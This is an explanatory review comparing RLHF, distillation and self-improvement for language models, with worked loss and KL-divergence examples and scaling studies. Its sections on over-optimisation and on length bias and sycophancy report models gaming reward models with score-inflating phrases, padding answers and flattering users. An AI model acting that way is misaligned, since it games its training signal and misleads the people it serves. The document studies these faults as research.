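# RLHF, distillation and self-improvement compared: cost, scaling and the evidence from open models

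## The three routes and the terms they share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), distillation and self-improvement are three kinds of post-training. Post-training follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict raw text, and shapes how the model answers. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger one. In self-improvement, a model trains on its own answers after some check has sorted the good from the bad. Developers often combine these methods, and they disagree about which one improves a model's ability most for a given budget.

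### From predicting text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining adjusts them on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model.

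A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Even when it includes the correct answer, the model may not stop there. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF and post-training, shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. In slides for a University of Washington course, a model with only pretraining was asked for 2+2. It replied "Four", added that four becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then produced a passage in Chinese about catching up with light.

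Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach that habit. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. Training tries to lower the loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 6 + 4 and the example answer begins "17 × 6 = 102". A model that gave "102" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 at that point (with natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. The loss is calculated the same way whether the example answers come from a person or from another model.

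Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model writes a complete answer, called a rollout, and a person, a program or another model gives it a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next token, and the change of weights a policy update.

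*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the formulas for the two methods, which are more alike than their names suggest. Both methods change the log-probability of answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises it for answers that somebody supplied, weighting them all equally. Reinforcement learning changes it for answers the model has just written, weighting each in proportion to its reward. Practical algorithms such as GRPO compare each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so that below-average answers become less likely.

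### Who supplies the signal

The three routes differ in where the verdict on an answer comes from, and some prompts suit one source much better than another. Two prompts that differ in this way are a request for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler and the sum 17 × 6 + 4.

In RLHF the verdict comes from people. The model writes two letters and a person picks the better one, perhaps because it states when the boiler failed and asks for a repair by a certain day without threatening anybody. Thousands of these choices are used to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new letters. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to write letters that score higher. Lambert points out that the method exists because people can recognise a helpful answer far more easily than they can write down a formula for one. People can also compare two worked solutions to the sum,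 but this is a poor use of their time because a calculator can check the answer, and a rater in a hurry may prefer a neat solution that ends in the wrong answer, 96.

In distillation, a weaker model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher. Whether the prompt asks for a letter or a sum, the teacher either writes an answer that the student trains on with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or provides its probabilities for each next token, which the student trains to match. Neither prompt needs an answer key or a panel of raters, which is much of the method's appeal. However, a better model must already exist, and the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

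Self-improvement uses neither a teacher nor fresh human judgements. This is easy to arrange for the sum. The model writes eight solutions, a program compares each final number with 106, and training favours the solutions that pass. When the pass or fail serves as the reward, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program checks only the last line, so a solution whose two slips cancel out also passes. The letter has no number to compare, so the model can instead judge its own drafts against a list of requirements (names the fault, gives a date, stays polite), but this check is only as good as the model's judgement. If a stronger model judges the drafts, it acts as a teacher, which makes the method close to distillation.

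### Whose text the model trains on

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field first by where the training text comes from. Off-policy training uses text from another source, such as human examples, a teacher's solutions, or even answers from an earlier version of the same model. On-policy training uses text that the model has just produced with its current weights.

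Suppose the teacher's solution reads "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 4 = 106", but the student writes "17 × 6 = 92". The teacher's solution doesn't show how to continue from 92, because it doesn't contain that error. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) use a similar case to motivate getting the teacher's guidance at the student's own wrong step. They also warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from an error it didn't make.

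These errors can compound. If a student makes an error with small probability ε at each step, an answer of T steps contains about εT such errors. In the worst case, each one leaves the student in unfamiliar situations for all remaining steps, up to T, so the total error can grow as εT². Training the student on its own attempts, with a teacher correcting them, can reduce this growth to εT. The result comes from research on teaching machines by demonstration. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the same course, calls it more of an analogy for language models, whose losses compare probabilities rather than count right and wrong moves.

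Reinforcement learning also teaches the model little per attempt, even when training is on-policy, because a whole rollout gets a single score, however long it is. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to playing chess without a coach, where you learn whether you won but not which move lost the game. Training on a teacher's finished answers is more like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are all instructive but mostly come from positions a novice will seldom reach. On-policy distillation combines the two approaches by having the student write the answer and the teacher score every token.

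So each route doesn't correspond to just one of on-policy or off-policy training. Distillation can be either. RLHF is on-policy when a reward model scores fresh answers, and off-policy when developers train directly on a fixed file of old comparisons. Off-policy is also different from offline, which means learning from a fixed collection. Song and Zheng give a case that is harder to classify. A student's answers are on-policy when it writes them but become less so as its weights change. Having the teacher score them again updates the scores, but the text still comes from the older weights.

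### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A student that is to match a teacher's probabilities needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual one is KL divergence, which has two directions. Write T(w) for the teacher's probability of word w at some point in a text, and S(w) for the student's:

Forward KL = sum over all w of T(w) × log( T(w) / S(w) )

Reverse KL = sum over all w of S(w) × log( S(w) / T(w) )

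Forward and reverse KL both equal zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and are positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the words the teacher would generate, and reverse KL averages over the words the student would generate. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the more descriptive labels "teacher-to-student" and "student-to-teacher".

With the vocabulary cut to three words, the teacher in the letter example gives "repair" a probability of 0.50, "fix" 0.49 and "paint" 0.01 for the blank in "Please ___ the boiler". A student that could copy these probabilities would bring both measures to zero, so the choice of measure wouldn't affect where it ended up. But a more limited student might be able to reach only two settings, one spread evenly over the three words and one concentrated on "repair".

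| | repair | fix | paint | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Spread student | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Settled student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread student. The settled student almost never uses "fix", which the teacher uses about half the time, and that word alone adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91, to its total. Reverse KL is lower for the settled student. The spread student uses "paint" a third of the time and the teacher hardly ever does, which adds 1/3 × log(0.333/0.01), or 1.17, to the spread student's total. So training with forward KL yields a student that covers everything the teacher might write but sometimes uses "paint" where it makes no sense, while training with reverse KL yields one that uses "repair" nearly every time and has all but lost "fix", a good alternative.

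Textbooks call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the probabilities. A figure in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference by fitting a student restricted to a single bell curve to a teacher with two peaks. Forward KL spreads the student across both peaks, while reverse KL concentrates it on one.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) make the first half of this exact in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. They prove that a student trained to its optimum with forward KL has, on average, more entropy than its teacher, and that the excess equals the remaining forward KL. The boiler example fits this result, since the teacher's entropy is 0.74, the spread student's is 1.10, and the difference equals the forward KL of 0.36 in the table.

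Reverse KL has no such guarantee. If the spread student had been able to reach 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, its reverse KL would have been 0.43, lower than the settled student's 0.62, so reverse KL would also have favoured spreading. Zucchet and Linderman saw something similar in a small artificial model, where reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy but raised it once the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's choices were too varied.

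Ordinary SFT on a teacher's text minimizes forward KL. Words sampled from the teacher appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so the average SFT loss equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, and training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy. Reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities for words the student chose, which the text does not contain. A developer who can only buy finished answers from a closed model can therefore use only forward KL.

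On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, which makes their effects hard to separate. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems with each combination of KL direction (forward or reverse) and text source (teacher or student). Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the text. Using student-written text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. Each curve comes from a single training run, but the ordering held for all three teachers they tried. Reverse KL therefore seems to be what narrows the outputs of students trained with on-policy distillation, and a developer who wants to avoid this can change the KL direction while still training on the student's own text.

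### What the names cover

"Distillation" has two meanings, as Lambert notes in the later lecture. In the older, technical sense, it means training a student model to match the teacher's full probabilities. In everyday use, it means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, as when people say that one company's model distils another's. Training on outputs requires only the text, whereas matching probabilities token by token requires a teacher that exposes them and, ordinarily, a student that splits text into the same tokens. Matching probabilities therefore works best within a laboratory's own family of models.

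In post-training, "self-improvement" means that a model gets better by training on its own checked outputs. People also use the term, often as "recursive self-improvement", in a separate debate about AI systems that do AI research and design their successors.

RLVR is harder to classify. It meets the definition of self-improvement because the model writes the answers, a program checks them, and the training uses neither a teacher nor human preferences. People may have written the answer key before training, but nobody judges the model's answers. This classification is a convention, though, and Lambert lists RLVR as a separate training stage alongside SFT and RLHF. Many papers use only the term "RL". Jiang and colleagues use it for rewards from both human and automated feedback, and Thinking Machines Lab uses it for grading whether a rollout solves the problem, whoever does the grading.

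The loose label misleads readers when someone cites an experiment. Most published tests of "RL against distillation" use RLVR on mathematics or code, where a program can mark the answer. These tests compare learning from a teacher model with learning from automatically marked answers. Their results apply to prompts like 17 × 6 + 4 and give no direct evidence about RLHF, which is strongest on prompts like the letter to the landlord.

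## How RLHF works and where its gains level off

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of RLHF that most later accounts start from. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses, applied the method to its base model GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

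The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these demonstrations for SFT. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers written by the model. Ranking nine answers produces 36 paired comparisons, so contractors make more comparisons for each answer they read than if they saw pairs one at a time. But the comparisons overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They had to keep every pair from one prompt in the same training step.

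A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed the layer that produces token probabilities and added one that produces a single number. To fit these numbers to the contractors' choices they used the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A:

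P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores one letter to the landlord at 1.2 and another at 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the formula gives a 0.69 chance that a rater prefers the first letter. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks the second letter, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training moves the two scores to lower the loss, and it moves them more than twice as strongly after the surprising choice as after the expected one. The scores stop moving, on average, when about 69 raters in 100 prefer the first letter. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the loss, because only the difference matters, which let Ouyang and colleagues shift the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

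People disagree about which of two responses is better, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. Contractors who compared the same pair agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would.

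### Optimising with a KL penalty

The last stage needs prompts but no new labels, and InstructGPT used about 31,000 of them. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, to maximise this quantity:

Objective = average of [ r(y) − β × log( P(y) / P₀(y) ) ]

Here y is an answer the model has just written, P(y) is its probability under the current weights, and P₀(y) is its probability under the SFT model that training started from. If an answer scores 2.0 and is now 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is β × ln 20, or about 3.0β. With β = 0.1, this lowers the reward from 2.0 to 1.7. Averaged over the model's own answers, ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) is the reverse KL divergence, with the current model as the student and the SFT model as the teacher. The penalty is needed because the reward model has only learned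 to judge answers like the SFT model's.

The objective has an exact best solution, which Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, restate:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two letters, which scored 1.2 and 0.4. With β at 0.5, the ideal model writes the higher-scoring letter about five times as often as the other. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty and raises that ratio to nearly 3,000, so the model almost always writes the letter that raters only moderately preferred.

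Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading and translation, but mixing pretraining text into the training updates closed much of that gap.

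### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads:

r(y) = β × log( P*(y) / P₀(y) ) + β × log Z

A Bradley-Terry comparison uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. What remains contains no reward model, only the probabilities of two answers under two language models. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this fact. With "win" for the answer the rater preferred and "lose" for the other, the loss for one comparison is:

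Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(win) / P₀(win) ) − log( P(lose) / P₀(lose) ) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred letter by 3 and lowered that of the other by 3. With β at 0.1, the bracket contributes 0.6, σ gives 0.65 and the loss is 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start.

PPO usually runs four models: the one in training, the starting model, the reward model and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. DPO needs only the first two, and its training loop looks much like SFT. However, DPO normally trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the answers the model writes as it changes are never scored.

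### How many comparisons, and how soon they go stale

Meta used far more human data than OpenAI had. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open-weight chat models, reports 1,418,091 comparisons. For each one, annotators chose the better of two answers and rated it significantly, slightly or barely better. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It collected the comparisons in weekly batches and used them to produce five successive versions of the chat model.

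Meta collected each batch of comparisons with the latest chat model because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model might be trained on clumsy letters to landlords, where the better letter was usually the one that gave the date the boiler failed. Once the chat model always gives the date, those comparisons don't help the reward model choose between two competent letters. Competent pairs are also harder to judge. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs they called significantly different and on only 55% of those they called nearly equal. As a chat model improves, more of its pairs may well be nearly equal.

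Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected fewer comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and took more care over each. Their 40,476 samples are about a thirty-fifth of Meta's total. Three to five people judged each sample, drawn from a pool of more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. Judges of science questions needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed experience as software engineers. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped samples where even these were far apart. This filtering partly explains the high agreement they report, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

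HelpSteer3 also shows that old comparisons can still be useful. Seventeen models wrote its answers, but Llama 3.3 70B, which NVIDIA then trained, was not one of them. Training against a HelpSteer3 reward model still raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. However, this was a single round of training, and the reward model had itself started from Llama 3.3. Meta's warning is about several rounds of training, over which the model moves further from the answers people have judged. NVIDIA used a relative of GRPO because it had done substantially better than PPO and DPO on similar data in an earlier NVIDIA test.

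### Over-optimisation

A reward model approximates human judgement, and training a language model hard enough against it produces answers that score well without being good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have required too many labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

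They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

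Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak gain is 1.0 at d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of six gives a gain of 0.75. Keeping the best of 22,000 also gives 0.75, because at that point selection mostly picks out the proxy's mistakes. A larger reward model lowers β. If β fell to 0.2, the peak would move to d = 2.5 and the gain there would rise to 1.25.

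One test prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic. With 30,000 answers, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model also scored well. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

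Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings, and *Llama 2* reports that the penalty helped stabilise training and limit exploitation of the reward model.

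Their formula can also be used to roughly estimate the value of fresh comparisons. If developers split the same total distance d into k stages and train a new reward model for each, the gain rises by β × d × log k. At the distance where the gain from a single reward model peaks, that gain is β × d, so five stages would bring 2.6 times as much. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The estimate may explain why Meta kept paying for new batches.

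DPO has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The curve predicted the score's rise and fall with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### What more data and compute buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak grows with the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows as the smaller of √(log M) and √K. The log M limit reflects how slowly the best answer improves as more are sampled. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers beats the average by about √(2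 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of 2M.

This implies very slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by 40%, and another tenfold increase adds 9%. By the same rule, doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence, and going further risks over-optimisation.

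To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The rule explained 99% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest model, against 80% for growth with √M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. Growth with log M fit almost as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data therefore firmly support slow growth but are weaker evidence for its exact form. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, because the proof assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it, whereas a neural reward model generalises. However, the experiments used simulated raters and selected among existing answers, without training a policy.

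In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Larger policies start with higher scores, so they have less left to gain. The largest policy was also much larger than the reward model, but this cannot fully explain the decline, because the gains shrank in the same way with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

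The 9-billion-parameter model gained little from extra compute after an initial improvement. It averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks after SFT. PPO with four answers per prompt and the 32-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 53.5, and using 16 answers raised it only to 53.6. With more than 200,000 prompts available, most of the improvement on reasoning tests came early in training, while the reward kept rising to the end. Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less well than pretraining and suspect that errors in the reward model are a cause.

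That conclusion needs a qualification missing from the paper's title. The reward model learned from correctness labels for mathematics and code as well as from human preferences, and the main reported gains are on problems with definite answers. Hou and colleagues also tested general chat, using AlignBench with the reasoning questions removed. On that test, the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one. They suggest that the larger one had learned the noise in people's preferences.

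Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a plateau at greater scale at ByteDance. They added five million prompts to an existing million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be the best available. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained phrases that inflated the score, a problem known as reward hacking. This happened more often at higher scores. The model's answers also became steadily less varied, which gives reinforcement learning fewer distinct answers to choose between.

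To address the plateau, they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, and trained on code and mathematics before adding everything else. This raised the overall score on their own test set by 1.1 points over ordinary PPO. Of the reward sources they compared, programs that check the answer were the least prone to reward hacking, followed by a reward model that could see a correct answer. Their solution therefore partly replaced RLHF with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

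### Larger and better reward models

If errors in the reward model cause the plateau, better reward models should raise it. Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy from each week's comparisons when the project ended, and larger models gained more from the same data. But collecting millions of careful judgements is difficult, so more recent work has looked for substitutes.

Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange vote on each other's answers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned those votes into 15 million comparisons and trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them. With more data, models of every size got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors and fluent answers that missed the question. On questions with a definite answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests. On tests of subjective preference, neither data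 nor size produced any trend. The paper attributes this partly to style. Length and polish had less influence on the larger reward models' judgments, while some of the subjective tests continued to reward both.

Dou and colleagues trained their reward model, POLAR, on a different task. It first learns from synthetic text to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, which requires no human labels. A small amount of human ranking then adapts it to people's preferences. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer in creative writing 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for earlier reward models. Training Llama 3.1 8B with POLAR raised its average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. The reward model's loss also fell predictably as compute increased. But POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which either a person or a strong language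 model can write. If a model writes it, some of the gain is distillation.

Other reward models write a critique before they give a score. *RM-R1* (2025) trained such models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gained more from the training, though three sizes are weak evidence for a scaling law. In some families of ordinary reward models, by contrast, the small version beat the large one. NVIDIA's critique-writing version of HelpSteer3 scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, against 82.4% for the best ordinary one. Averaging 32 critiques raised its score to 85.5%. Each critique takes more than 100 times the compute of an ordinary score, which the NVIDIA team considered impractical for RLHF, but DeepSeek has since replaced ordinary reward models with critique-writing ones in its pipeline for DeepSeek-V4.

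These results weaken the claim that RLHF has reached a fixed ceiling, but they don't overturn the pattern of diminishing returns. Most of them measure how well a reward model ranks finished answers, and Hou and colleagues found that such improvements carried over only partly to a policy trained against the reward model.

### Length bias and sycophancy

The most common results of reward hacking are answers that are too long and too agreeable. Both start from a slight bias in the comparisons, which training amplifies. Suppose two letters are equally good except that one opens by complimenting the user, and 55% of raters prefer that one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the letter with the compliment a reward advantage of 0.2. If the starting model adds the compliment half the time and β is 0.05, the exact solution adds it 98% of the time.

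Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how much their reward models favoured longer answers. Their English reward model chose a correct answer over a wrong one 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was padded. A second reward model, trained on comparisons in other languages, dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet the policy trained with the English reward model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 69.8 for the policy trained with the second. A language model judges Arena Hard, so the most likely explanation is that the judge also favours longer answers to some extent, though the English comparisons may also have taught the policy more that is useful. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, correcting for length during training did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

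Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, for instance when they gave up a correct answer because the user questioned it. In existing preference data, people comparing answers were more likely to choose those that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

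With sycophancy, the labels themselves favor the wrong answers, so even a perfect reward model would learn it. Gao and colleagues measured a different fault, in which the proxy reward model diverges from its labels, and more labels reduce that gap. They note that their experiment leaves out faulty labels because its gold model is correct by definition. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

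### Feedback from AI

Human comparisons are slow to collect and cost far more than a model's, so developers began using language models to make them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written list of principles and rewrote them. SFT on the rewritten answers produced the starting model for reinforcement learning. They then had a language model choose the better of two answers according to one of the principles, and used those choices to train the reward model. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

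Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI preference labels in *RLAIF* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. On summarising, raters preferred the model trained with AI feedback to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant. On harmful requests, raters judged 88% of the answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. AI feedback also beat SFT when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained, so the gain did not depend on a stronger teacher.

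Similar averages can hide different errors. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note that GPT-4, which labelled two widely used open datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, even though they had access to the strongest models.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) tested which mixture of human and AI labels produces the best reward model. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both a human and an AI, and trained a program to predict how well each mixture would work. The mixture it chose beat all-human and all-AI labels by 7 to 13% on a standard test of reward models. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This supports sending difficult prompts to people and routine ones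 to a model, although human labels helped less on the most extreme prompts than on moderate ones.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

The main reason to use RLHF is to train models on tasks that a program cannot grade. NVIDIA gives the example of a story, where a program cannot tell whether the plot is good or the pace is right. Much of what people ask for is of this kind. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

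RLHF's limits are hard to measure on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing stories. The results must be judged either by people, who are expensive, or by a language model, which may share the reward model's biases. The scaling studies avoided this problem by simulating the raters or concentrating on reasoning problems. The evidence for a plateau is therefore strongest on tasks where RLVR could be used instead, and weaker for writing letters and stories.

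Even where a program can check the answer, people may judge it on other qualities too. NVIDIA trained one reward model only on the HelpSteer3 comparisons of code, and it picked the correct program on JudgeBench 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance. JudgeBench counts only whether the code works, but the engineers who made the comparisons were also told to consider clear comments and good style.

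## Distillation from a teacher's finished answers

Once a strong model exists, developers can train other models on its output without hiring thousands of annotators. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert judges that strong models now write better SFT answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In offline distillation, the teacher writes the text before training starts, and training does not use the student's own attempts.

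### Matching probabilities or copying text

The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities or from its text. With T(w) and S(w) again standing for the teacher's and the student's probability of word w, the two losses are:

Probability loss = − sum over positions and over all words w of T(w) × log S(w)

Text loss = − sum over positions of log S(the word the teacher wrote)

Training on the teacher's text uses the ordinary SFT loss, and the student learns less per token from it than from the teacher's probabilities. In the boiler example, the teacher splits almost evenly between "repair" and "fix". If the student starts with a third on each of "repair", "fix" and "paint", one update on the teacher's probabilities raises "repair" and "fix" by similar amounts and lowers "paint". One update on a letter in which the teacher happened to write "repair" raises only that word, and lowers "fix"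 as much as "paint". The two methods agree only on average, over many letters, about half of which say "fix".

Developers sometimes soften the teacher's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, "paint" rises from 0.01 to about 0.07, and the student learns more about how the teacher ranks unlikely words. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

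The probability loss requires access to the teacher's weights or probabilities, and the teacher must process every training token. The text loss also works with closed models behind a paid interface, though their owners often object. Matching whole answers exactly is impossible because it would require summing a loss over every answer the teacher might write. Lambert traces the usual shortcut to Kim and Rush, who in 2016 trained students on a single answer that the teacher rated as highly probable.

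### Larger datasets and longer answers

Text distillation datasets have grown about a thousandfold in tokens since 2023. Lambert gives rough sizes for three that developers often start from: Alpaca from Stanford, Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenThoughts 3, which Guha, Marten and colleagues built to teach mathematics, code and science (*OpenThoughts*, 2025).

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
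|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 | about 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

From Alpaca to OpenThoughts 3, the number of examples grew 23-fold and their average length grew 43-fold. Most of the added length comes from reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The examples in OpenThoughts 3 cover about 75,000 questions, since Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each one. In their tests, training on many answers to a few questions worked about as well as training on one answer to each of many questions.

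In early 2025, other researchers took the opposite approach and trained on about a thousand examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long traces. SFT on these raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved on the 30-problem test than with the selected 1,000.

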